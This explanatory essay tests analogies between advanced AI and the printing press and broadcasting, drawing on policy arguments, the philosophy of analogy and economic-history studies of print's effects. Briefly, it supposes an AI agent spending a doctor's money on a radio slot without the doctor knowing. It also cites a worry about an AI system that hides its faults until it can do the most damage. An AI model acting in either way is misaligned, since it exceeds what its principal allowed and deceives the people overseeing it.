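# Comparing advanced AI with printing and broadcasting: where the analogies mislead

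## What people claim when they compare AI with printing or broadcasting

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and older communication technologies became common after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By far the most common comparison is with the press that the German craftsman Johannes Gutenberg built in the mid-fifteenth century. Radio and television come up less often. Economists, historians, former regulators and journalists have all made the comparison, usually to support a conclusion about AI, such as that it will turn out well in the end or that governments should deal with it in a certain way.

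This kind of reasoning is an analogy, an inference that what held for one thing will hold for another because the two are alike in some respect. The source case is the familiar one (here printing or broadcasting), and the target case is the one the conclusion is about (here advanced AI). A disanalogy is a difference between the two that may make the inference fail. Many differences are harmless. For example, presses use ink and data centres don't, but no conclusion that people want to draw about AI depends on that.

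### How one message reaches its reader

Following a single message through each machine helps show which differences are harmless. Suppose a doctor discovers that a town's well water is making people ill and wants everyone to boil it.

With a press, the doctor writes a notice and takes it to a printer. A compositor picks out small metal letters one at a time and arranges them into a page of type. Then comes a good deal of manual work: Open Culture's *See How The Gutenberg Press Worked* (2016) describes a specially trained staff inking the type, squaring up the paper and turning a stiff lever. Each turn gives one more sheet with the same words on it, misprints included, and somebody has to carry the sheets around town. (Printing from carved wooden blocks is older. What Gutenberg introduced to Europe was movable type, letters that a printer can take apart and use again for the next page.)

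With a broadcaster, the doctor reads the notice into a microphone, a transmitter sends it out as radio waves, and every receiver tuned to the station plays the same words at the same moment. Broadcasting means sending one identical programme to many receivers at once, as radio and television do. Radio equipment can also be used in other ways. Guglielmo Marconi reported hearing Morse code from across the Atlantic in December 1901, and for the next two decades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 4* (2026), wireless carried coded messages between named stations, mostly from ship to shore. Households had no reason to own a receiver until broadcast radio arrived in the 1920s.

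A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces new text in reply to a request. When a resident types, "My stomach hurts, can I still drink from the well?", the model builds a reply rather than passing on the doctor's notice unchanged. It adds one word or piece of a word at a time, at each step calculating which continuations are likely, given the question and the reply so far. The notice may have shaped that reply, because the training text included it or because the program found it on the web. A neighbour who asks the same thing may get different sentences. The reply may be better than the notice, for example if it mentions baby formula, which the doctor forgot, or it may be wrong. Nobody wrote its sentences, and usually nobody checked them before the resident read them.

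An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, accounts or machines, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents are built around a large language model. The doctor now just tells the agent to make sure the town knows, without writing a notice. The agent might look up a list of households, draft one message for parents and another for restaurants, send both from the doctor's email account, and check which emails bounced. It might also buy a slot on the local radio station, which the doctor may not know about until the invoice arrives.

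### What the speaker may have in mind

Quite often people claim only that AI is a big change. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, opens Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024) by calling AI "the biggest thing since" movable type. Sidley (2026), in the newspaper column *Crossed Wires* of 25 October, repeats the entrepreneur Salim Ismail's line that we are living through "20 Gutenberg presses", and complains that commentators treat language models as the only one. Raven, in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, quotes an interview in which the historian Ada Palmer says that there has been a single Gutenberg revolution, the computer, and that generative AI is its latest stage after the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone and social media. Nobody has a unit for counting these revolutions, and it's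 hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement. Claims about the size of the change also leave open whether it is good.

Speakers tend to treat the speed of change and its eventual size as one question. Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, notes that print came in stages: bulky Bibles in 1450, pocket books forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers and news riders twenty years after that. When Luther issued his Ninety-Five Theses in Wittenberg in 1517, a printed version appeared in London within seventeen days, and people in both cities could remember scribes taking six months over one book. Palmer finds this history reassuring because she sees information revolutions as the normal state of human life, and because we now know about safety nets and retraining, which the Gutenberg generations did not. But she also expects this revolution to go faster,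 and Wheeler, writing in 2024, was certain that AI-driven change would never again be as slow as it had been in recent months. Both have identified a difference between AI and the earlier technologies in their own comparisons. That difference doesn't weaken a claim about how large the effects will eventually be, but it does matter to Palmer's reassurance, since a displaced typist needs time to retrain.

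Another claim is that AI, like printing, spreads knowledge, which is probably what most people think of when someone mentions Gutenberg. In Education Next's *Educators Must Adapt to AI, but They Need Help*, a university teacher calls AI "the printing press of our time" because it widens access to learning, and has students use it as a daily tutor. Emily Chamlee-Wright, president of the Institute for Humane Studies (IHS), an American organisation that promotes classical liberal ideas in universities, made a broader case in the magazine *Persuasion*. IHS's *Our Gutenberg Moment* (2025) quotes her as granting that the comparison "might sound like a stretch" and then listing the parallels: AI makes information easier to produce and pass on, helps people discover and invent, and lowers barriers between languages and disciplines. Her institute adds that AI is upending cultural and academic norms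 much as print did.

The book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) flatly rejects these comparisons in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*. She regards the phrase in her title as a slogan presented as history, popular with people who have technology to sell. In the story it tells, Gutenberg freed medieval minds and AI will lift us higher still. She complains that this story leaves out the environmental damage, the surveillance and the labour that AI companies have taken without paying.

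Palmer also expects AI to let ordinary people make things that only studios can make now, so that a Shakespeare student could hand in three filmed versions of a scene instead of an essay. The best-known recent comparison with television is less hopeful. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote *Everything Is Television* in the autumn of 2025, just after Meta and OpenAI had launched Vibes and Sora, two endless feeds of AI-generated video. He doubts that these feeds will turn everyone into a film-maker. He cites a rule of thumb that 90 percent of users watch, 9 percent remix and 1 percent create, along with figures showing that 94 percent of YouTube views go to 4 percent of the videos and 89 percent of TikTok views to 5 percent. The viewing figures show only that a few videos draw most of the views, which could stay true even if every student in the country made films.

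Thompson's "television" isn't broadcasting in the sense defined above, either. He takes the word from the critic Raymond Williams, who argued in 1974 that television had replaced separate works (a book, a play) with a continuous "flow". TikTok fits that description very well, yet it sends each viewer a different stream. Thompson fears solitude and a loss of sustained attention, as every medium takes on the traits that the critic Neil Postman saw in television: immediacy, emotion, spectacle and brevity. His comparison concerns how endless video affects viewers, so it has little bearing on AI that drafts contracts or writes software.

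Some speakers use the comparison to claim that old institutions will lose their authority. Wheeler describes print as taking information out of the hands of "the priestly and powerful". The media theorist Jeff Jarvis, in an interview recorded in November 2023 for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, recalls that readers at first distrusted print because anybody could produce a pamphlet, and trusted people they knew instead. He is glad to see the modern gatekeepers weakened. The American news anchor Walter Cronkite used to close his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is", but Jarvis says this wasn't true for many Americans. His evidence is about the internet, which has given a platform to people who had none, and in the interview he doesn't discuss whether chatbots give them a voice in the same way.

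*Orson Welles' 'War of the Worlds'* (Holm, 2025) retells the story of the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that supposedly sent Americans into a panic, and connects it with AI-generated deepfakes and the public's falling trust in media. According to the media scholar Michael Socolow, whom Holm interviewed, newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic to discredit a rival. If he is right, the story is at least as much about newspapers misleading people about radio as about radio misleading its listeners. Socolow concludes that readers and listeners should think harder about which sources they trust.

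### Lessons for governments

The comparisons are most specific, and contradict each other most openly, when they turn to policy. Wheeler argues from the history of printing that governments should oversee the effects of AI and give up on controlling the technology itself. Gutenberg's design was easy to copy, and within fifty years every major European city had a printing house. Pope Leo X could not control the presses, so in 1515 he forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls this "ham-handed" but keeps the principle of overseeing effects. He would use existing law against AI-assisted scams and discrimination, write new rules for digital abuses such as invasions of privacy, and set up expert agencies for effects that nobody has foreseen. His comparison relies on AI also being easy to copy. He cites an estimate that GitHub, a site where programmers share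 code, held more than 8,000 open-source generative models. The comparison is fair for models anyone can download but much weaker for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and Wheeler acknowledges that OpenAI's are closed.

IHS draws nearly the opposite lesson from the printing press. It argues that new ways of sharing ideas provoke a backlash, so defenders of a free society should make sure that law and regulation do not stifle innovation.

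People also draw opposite lessons from radio. In *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, the retired engineer Bob Topper recalls that early American stations chose their own frequencies and drowned each other out until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which declared that the airwaves belonged to the public. A second law followed in 1934. Topper wants Congress to declare public-domain knowledge a public asset in the same way, and to have a commission protect it and require AI systems to be truthful. The Sun Times News (2025) instead cites Herbert Hoover, who oversaw radio as commerce secretary and suggested that regulation should wait. It compares him to officials today who are wary of hampering AI in its early stages. Hoover's caution and the Radio Act both date from the 1920s, so the lesson depends largely on which year the speaker has in mind.

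The historian Bruce Schulman uses those years differently in TIME's *Today’s Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago*. Federal officials gave nearly all the best frequencies to commercial stations tied to the big networks. Other countries made other arrangements, and Americans could have done so too, so commercial dominance was a contingent consequence of radio, one that depended on institutions and choices. Radio's ability to carry a single speech to a whole country at once was a structural consequence, because it follows from how broadcasting works, whatever people decide. Schulman mentions AI only in passing, as a reason to remember how long decisions like the frequency allocation last.

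### Hope and alarm

Optimists and pessimists about AI both cite the printing press, and its benefits and harms sometimes appear in the same paragraph. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, then mentions the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He would still choose to have it "in a heartbeat". He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of print and nobody can foresee those of AI, and concludes that "we should take the plunge". A reader could accept everything on both lists and still fear AI, since the people who died in the religious wars were not the ones who benefited from the industrial revolution.

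Jarvis has drawn on print both to calm fears about AI and to warn about it. In the World Economic Forum interview, he argues against fear. He says technologies become important once they become boring, and when people ask whether we can control AI, he asks why they want to. He thinks the danger lies in what humans do with the machine. *Mark Twain warned us about AI over a century ago* (Jarvis, September 2026) describes how Twain tried to embrace the new technology of his age and ended up imagining ghostly "Duplicates" of humans that produce text endlessly.

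Old fears that are often cited as foolish can turn out to have been reasonable. To show that resistance is futile, Wheeler quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out", and likens the warning to Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon". But Wheeler also lists the Reformation among the effects of printing, and the Reformation did root out the old Church in England, so the vicar's fear was reasonable from his position.

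Most of these speakers disagree about what the press did or what to learn from it. Critics of the comparison, of whom the historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best known, mainly object that AI is too unlike a press or a transmitter. Those machines pass on what a person has already decided to say, whereas AI systems compose text, choose among options and carry out tasks. If that is right, the critics say, even an accurate history of printing may be a poor guide to AI.

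## Writing the comparison out as an argument

Whether AI is too different from the printing press for a comparison to be useful depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. The slogan "AI is the new printing press" has no conclusion, so there is nothing to check. Writing the comparison out as premises and a conclusion fixes this. The premises should include any that the speaker skipped because they seemed obvious, since these are often the doubtful ones.

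### Likenesses across and causes within

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the simplest form of such an argument. Let S be the source case and T the target case:

1. S and T are alike in certain known respects, P.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So, plausibly, T has Q too, or a similar feature, Q*.

The argument is that the press and AI both make text cheaper to produce (P), and the press helped bring about modern science (Q), so AI will plausibly help bring about some comparable advance (Q*). "Plausibly" can mean that the conclusion is likely, or only that it deserves serious consideration. People sometimes argue for the weaker claim and then plan as if they had shown the stronger one.

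Bad arguments fit this form as easily as good ones. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that they have living inhabitants. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 to lay out such arguments in two columns, one for each case. The argument about science looks like this in her layout:

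| The press (source case) | AI (target case) |
|---|---|
| Made text cheaper to produce | Makes text cheaper to produce |
| Spread faster than rulers could respond | Is spreading faster than legislators can respond |
| Helped bring about modern science | Will help bring about a comparable advance? |

Each row shows a likeness between the two cases, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. The features in a column belong to the same case, and Hesse called a link between two of them a vertical relation. She required this link to be causal. Reid had many likenesses but no reason to think that having a moon leads to having inhabitants. The middle row of the press table may have the same weakness. Perhaps print did spread faster than the rulers of Europe could control it, but that supports the prediction only if it helped science advance.

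Extra similarities can even weaken an argument. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But it was probably a better place for life then, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold.

The philosopher Paul Bartha built a test out of these vertical relations. It adds two premises to the schema:

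- In S, there is a clear connection between P and Q (for a forecast, usually that P helped to cause Q).
- As far as anyone knows, T has whatever that connection depended on.

Whether it matters that a language model can give two neighbours different answers depends on why print helped science. If print helped because astronomers in different cities owned identical tables and could correct one another's errors, the model lacks the feature that helped, and the prediction that it will help science too needs other support. If print helped simply because more people could afford books, the difference hardly matters.

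It doesn't help much to ask whether AI is "essentially" different from a press, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Hesse, who wanted to reject any analogy with an essential difference in it. For example, an AI agent's ability to send emails on its own matters a great deal to a prediction about fraud and very little to one about the price of textbooks.

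Hesse's demand for a cause can also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including colour and a sulphurous smell. He guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link. But he also called for an experiment, and the metal rod it needed was cheap. Nobody has a similarly easy way to test the long-run effects of AI. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, so somebody has to check the facts each time.

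### Site, principle and mechanism

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), of Google Research, offer a method for this kind of comparison in *AI is (not) the new*. They complain that people who liken AI to the press rarely specify whether they mean how widely it spread texts, how much it damaged established authorities, how fast the change came, or some other property. A government that picks the wrong property may apply an old remedy to a problem that AI doesn't have.

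Their method begins with the site, the human activity that a technology acts on. The telegraph sped up news reports, but in commodity markets it helped create modern financial speculation, so "like the telegraph" could refer to either effect. They then identify what they call the governing logic, the principle by which the technology organises its material, and the mechanism, the physical or computational process that carries out that principle. A card catalogue and a search engine both help people find information by pointing to where it is, so they share a site and a governing logic but use different mechanisms, paper and software. A language model acts at the same site but has a different governing logic, because it composes an answer instead of pointing to a source.

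After naming the mechanism, Qadri and colleagues separate structural consequences from contingent ones. The press could print thousands of identical texts, which ended the errors that crept in when scribes copied from copies, and they class this as structural. They class the split in the Catholic Church as contingent because it also required movements to translate texts into local languages and princes willing to give political protection.

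A structural consequence should reappear wherever the mechanism does, but a contingent one should reappear only if the surrounding conditions do too. Someone who expects AI to break up a modern institution because print broke up the Church therefore has to explain who would support the breakup, as the princes did then.

The sorting isn't always straightforward, however. Cheap copying may have made a split much more likely without making it certain. Qadri and colleagues ask whether language models are opaque because they do statistics on such a large scale or because of choices, such as not publishing the training data.

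### The three sample arguments

Most comparisons that end in a forecast or a piece of advice are versions of one of three arguments. The reassurance argument is that AI will turn out well because print did:

1. The printing press disrupted society in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Over the long run it did far more good than harm.
3. AI is also disrupting society in ways that nobody can foresee.
4. So AI will also do far more good than harm over the long run.
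5. So nobody should hold AI back.

In this argument, AI resembles print in causing unforeseen disruption, but plagues cause that too, and it isn't what made print beneficial. The forecast also isn't enough to support the advice at the end, because AI might do more good than harm and still have better results if it arrived more slowly.

The alarm argument draws the opposite forecast from the same history:

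1. The press made it cheap to spread frightening and divisive claims.
2. Printed claims of this kind spread witch-hunting and helped to start religious wars.
3. AI makes it cheaper still to produce and spread such claims.
4. So AI will lead to persecution and violence of a similar kind.

This argument at least includes a proposed cause. But persecution seems to have depended on more than printing, since witch trials required courts as well as pamphlets. Historians would have to settle how much print was to blame.

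The regulation argument comes in two versions. One starts from the press:

1. The press gave people a new way to spread information and opinions.
2. Free countries left the press free, with no licence to print.
3. AI also gives people a new way to spread information and opinions.
4. So free countries should let people develop and use AI without a licence.

The other starts from broadcasting:

1. Radio was a powerful new means of communication.
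2. Governments required radio stations to hold licences.
3. AI is also a powerful new means of communication.
4. So governments should require AI developers to hold licences.

These two arguments have the same form and contradict each other, so neither can be convincing because of its form. Both leave out the reason for the old rule, which is as important in a legal argument as the cause is in a forecast. A series of British cases about careless work shows why. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because her ginger beer contained a dead snail, which she'd had no chance to discover beforehand. A later court extended the rule to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the rule did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and knew about the defects. The chance to inspect mattered,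 even though a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is. Someone who wants to license AI as governments licensed radio needs a reason of this kind. The original American reason for licensing radio was that stations were interfering with each other's broadcasts.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen's version of the reassurance argument is much better than the five lines above. It appears in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), where he says he would choose the printing press "in a heartbeat". Cowen thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble of American dominance abroad and no radical technological change. He expects the bubble to burst whatever anyone decides about AI, so he thinks carrying on as before is not an option.

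He extends his point about the unforeseen effects of print to fire and fossil fuels, and recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific long-run scenario as unlikely, human extinction included. He also explains why intelligent people keep arguing themselves into fear, and the bias he describes is probably real. It is easier to describe how everything might end than how a whole society would adapt, so the longer people talk, the worse the future looks to them.

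Cowen argues that we face radical uncertainty anyway, and should ask whether we get something in return. This is his answer to the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. He thinks AI might bring widely available intelligence, help against other threats to human survival, and a longer American lead over China, with which he sees no prospect of agreement. He supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, May 2023), he also argued that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

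Delaying a technology can also harm people, though it is hard to identify them. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Kelly Bets On Civilization* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists were sure they were saving the world, but in Aaronson's view they forced it to keep burning fossil fuels.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to put numbers on the cost of waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and expects that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it. With it they would have about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old.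 If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. The formula also only adds up years of life, so it would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people if the other three lived 1,400 years each, because their 4,200 years exceed the 4,000 that all 100 would live without it. Few people would accept such a launch. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is often zero if the risk is low and usually a few years if it is higher.

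Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. His argument doesn't depend on a comparison with printing, so someone can find it persuasive and still think the printing press is a poor guide to AI.

### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Alexander replied to Cowen's essay with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that "it'll be fine" because "we have no idea what will happen". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, and that uncertainty would not be comforting.

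Alexander suggests a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, which is that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, so the risk from AI must be close to zero. He counters with a different count. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one on the human family tree, and each time the earlier one was gone afterwards, so the risk must be close to 100 percent. An anthropologist might object that a species can turn into its successor without being killed by it. Still, the choice between the two counts depends on whether AI is more like an invention or a new species, which is what the two sides disagree about.

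Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction has a 1 percent chance because it is only one of a hundred possible futures, but then listing more futures would lower the risk. He also can't mean that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar fault. He would give a 50 percent chance to any statement he knew nothing about. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50 percent chance. His actual estimate of the extinction risk, 33 percent, comes from thinking about AI in particular.

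He is also a little unfair to Cowen. He quotes the passage about distant possibilities and then the call to "take the plunge", but leaves out the paragraphs in between on stasis, benefits and China, which Cowen relies on as well as uncertainty. But the uncertainty weakens those arguments too. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, nobody can foresee that it will prolong American dominance, or that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as Cowen expects.

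The end of stasis doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, either. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group agrees with Cowen that people can't prevent the change. It would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Cowen's best objection to such a plan is probably China, and the history of printing is little help in judging whether the United States and China could make a deal.

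Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who answered the essay, agrees with Cowen about nearly every past technology and about the AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4. He disagrees about machines that are smarter and faster than people and can copy themselves. He expects such machines to take control of the future by default, and thinks we can predict this without predicting the details. If we do have to build them one day, he would work on making them safe first.

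Mowshowitz also suspects that people in 1440 could have made decent broad predictions about print. The vicar of Croydon made one a century later, if Wheeler quotes him correctly. But Mowshowitz's rule that more powerful things take over from less powerful ones is a lesson from past cases, so it also has to pass Bartha's test. Someone would need to establish what gave humans control over other animals, and whether AI systems would have it.

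### Can people correct the mistakes afterwards?

The reassurance argument also depends on people being able to put things right if AI goes wrong, a premise its supporters seldom state. People could do this after the invention of printing, at least well enough that Cowen is glad printing was invented. But printing is only one case, and nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

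In an Astral Codex Ten post against dismissing warnings, Alexander gives the example of a drug of unknown safety. Someone takes 100 milligrams against advice and is fine. The same happens at 250 and at 500, and the adviser starts to look like a fraud. Then the person takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The safe doses were evidence about doses of that size. Likewise, if AI is a much larger change than print, the fact that Europe survived print is little evidence about how we will fare with AI.

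Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power and calls technology a great bet. He objects only to bets that could lose everything. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* he imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day, double or nothing, on a coin flip that she guesses correctly 75 percent of the time. Each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets all her money five days in a row, she ends up with about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76 percent chance of ending up with nothing, because one wrong guess ruins her. Under the Kelly rule, from finance, she should bet half her money each time. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were losing bets from which society mostly recovered. Developing a technology that could destroy the world is like betting all the money, and if humanity did that ten times at even odds, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving.

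The number ten and the even odds are only illustrations, and the Kelly rule is for someone who bets repeatedly. Superintelligence might be a single bet, which Alexander estimates humanity has about a two-in-three chance of surviving. He also admits that even the first vaccination had some minuscule chance of killing everyone, so the rule can't be never to take such a risk. Someone still has to decide how small the chance must be. From Bostrom's point of view, people alive today will lose everything anyway if they wait long enough. He and Alexander differ partly over whether the stake is the lives of those people or the survival of humanity.

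Economists have studied the same question for less drastic harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best pace depends on how people learn about harms. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, using it sooner generally reveals them sooner. This argument for adopting AI sooner is stronger if society can reverse its decision.

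The harms that Gans has in mind, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Some of these are reversible. A school that finds its essay assignments no longer measure anything can go back to handwritten exams next term. That suggests a more modest reassurance argument:

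1. Print did lasting good partly because people could see its harms and respond, for example by answering a bad book or changing a law.
2. Some uses of AI also leave people able to see the harms and respond.
3. So for those uses, it is reasonable to go ahead and correct mistakes along the way.

If the first premise is historically accurate, this argument includes the cause that the original lacked. It works for homework, but not for the kind of AI that worries Alexander most, a faulty system that pretends to work well until it can do the most damage, because nobody would know there was anything to correct.

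## Checking the history of printing and radio

Even the modest reassurance argument depends on a historical claim, that people saw the harms of print and responded to them. The bolder arguments make larger claims about science, witch-hunting and religious war. If those claims are false, the arguments fail even if AI closely resembles the printing press. Historians still dispute many of these claims, and there is very little evidence for some of the most popular stories.

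### Did print make texts reliable?

Most claims about what print did for learning go back to the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who published *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* in 1979. She argued that print made copies of an edition alike, so a reader in Kraków could direct a reader in Paris to a particular line on a page. In her account, print also kept texts from decaying. Scribes add errors each time they copy, whereas a printer can collect corrections from readers and put them into the next edition. And because copies spread widely, scholars could own books that contradicted each other. In 1563 the astronomer Tycho Brahe, still a teenager, had one set of planetary tables in the tradition of Ptolemy and another based on Copernicus. He compared both with the sky as Jupiter passed close to Saturn and found both wrong, one by about a month.

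In Eisenstein's title, an "agent of change" means a cause of change, in the sense that frost can cause a pipe to crack. She didn't think presses decided anything, and she wrote "an agent" because she thought there were others. Readers who know the word from AI agents, which do choose among options, could easily misread her.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that people did come to trust printed books, but that the press itself does not explain why. Early readers had good reasons to doubt them. Printers issued pirated editions and put false names on title pages. They also corrected pages partway through a run and bound the corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of the first collected edition of Shakespeare's plays differ from one another. To know whether a book was genuine, a reader had to know something about the people who had made it. In London the Stationers'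 Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned which title and searched its members' workshops. Even Brahe, Eisenstein's model reader, set up his own press and paper mill on his island to control how his books were made.

Johns shows how much work it took to make printed books trustworthy, but the fair comparison is with manuscripts. Two printed copies of Shakespeare's plays with different misprints are still far more alike than two copies by different scribes. So print probably made reliable texts much easier to produce but didn't guarantee them. The end of copying errors, which Qadri and colleagues class as structural, was partly contingent because it depended on guilds, reputations and the honesty of printers.

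The objection doesn't affect other claims about print. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, cites Johns in a footnote and points out that the press could help the Reformation simply by copying texts quickly. Misprints would have mattered little for this purpose, since readers would still understand a pamphlet calling the pope the Antichrist.

The effects of print also depended on the ideas available to print. New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a blog post written in reply to Cowen and others, argues that the press spread ideas but didn't produce them. It gives more credit to the written methods of calculation that reached Europe with Arabic numerals in the thirteenth century. Anyone who follows the steps gets the same answer, and the post suggests that the habit of checking results this way prepared people for experimental science.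 The two causes are hard to separate, though, because printers were soon selling arithmetic textbooks. The first known printed one, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, begins by saying that young men who wanted to go into trade kept asking for it.

### Comparing towns with and without a press

Economists have tried to measure the effects of the printing press by comparing towns. But printers preferred to settle in large towns with universities and rich customers, so the differences found in a simple comparison may be due to whatever attracted the printers rather than to the press.

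In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) identified 205 European cities that acquired a press between 1450 and 1500. Nobody has income figures for so many cities that far back, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. Between 1500 and 1600, the printing cities grew by about 20 percentage points more than the others. The gap stayed about the same when he allowed for size, universities, ports, rivers and political institutions. The printing cities had not grown significantly faster in the century before.

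Those controls could still miss some hidden advantage, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle or its apprentices. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Economists call a factor like distance from Mainz an instrumental variable. It must influence who gets the treatment (here, a press) and must not affect the outcome in any other way.

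The calculation is short. Take two otherwise similar cities, one about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as the other (one unit on a logarithmic scale). The farther city was 6 percentage points less likely to have an early press, and its growth over the next century was lower by 0.03 on the same kind of scale. If the missing presses explain all of the missing growth, then

effect of a press = 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5.

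The unrounded figures give 0.58, which means a printing city grew by about 78 percentage points more than it would have without the press.

That number is much less certain than it looks. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's size. Dittmar reports no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth before printing, from 1400 to 1500. But his estimate for that century was −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for the next century. It is statistically insignificant only because it is less precise. (An earlier version of the calculation gave the opposite sign, also without significance.) Cities near Mainz may already have had some other advantage before printing.

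Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, goes further and doubts the whole method. By 1480 more than 120 cities across Europe had presses, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have mattered in 1500. She also tested a similar method that uses distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, to predict which cities became Protestant. When she replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, distance from 24 of them also predicted conversion. One of the 24 was Rome, and closeness to the pope is not a plausible cause of Protestantism. Neighbouring cities tend to be alike, so distance from almost anywhere can seem to predict an outcome.

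Dittmar had anticipated part of this. He repeated his calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found a significant effect only for Mainz. His method therefore passed a test that the Wittenberg method failed. Still, since he and Zhao tested different outcomes, the safest part of his study is probably the plain comparison, which shows a 20-point gap.

Nearly all of the growth advantage came from ports, a narrower finding that may be more useful to anyone arguing about AI. Among the cities Dittmar could follow for five centuries, ports with an early press were about four times as large, relative to other ports, as one would otherwise expect by 1600. The gain for inland cities was too small to distinguish from zero. Dittmar attributes the difference to manuals that taught merchants bookkeeping and currency conversion, which were most useful in ports.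 This is plausible, but there were only 16 ports with an early press. If he is right, print helped most where people already had a use for what it taught.

Rubin used the same instrument to study the Reformation, with 756 cities. At first glance the press seems to have had no effect or even the wrong one, since about 30 percent of cities with an early press were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 percent of the others. His estimates of how many percentage points a press added to a city's chance of being Protestant depend heavily on the method:

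| Method | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for the city's known features | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Using distance from Mainz | 52 | 44 | 29 |

When the article appeared in a journal, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, put the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more.

The jump from 0 to 52 is very large. To explain it, Rubin argues that the Church was one of the printers' best early customers, ordering indulgences, service books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Bishops' seats and university towns therefore attracted presses and also resisted Luther, which would hide the effect of the press in an ordinary comparison. That could well be true, but it means the whole effect by 1530 depends on the instrument. Cologne printed more books than almost any other German-speaking city and stayed Catholic.

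Rubin's proposed mechanism, that a local press gave preachers cheap pamphlets to read aloud, is also open to question. Zhao found that Luther's pamphlets crossed the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of mostly German-speaking states, within about a year, but the first territories did not officially become Protestant until around 1525. By then most people who wanted to know what Luther thought could have found out. A local press may have helped in another way, such as by keeping an argument going for years after the news had arrived.

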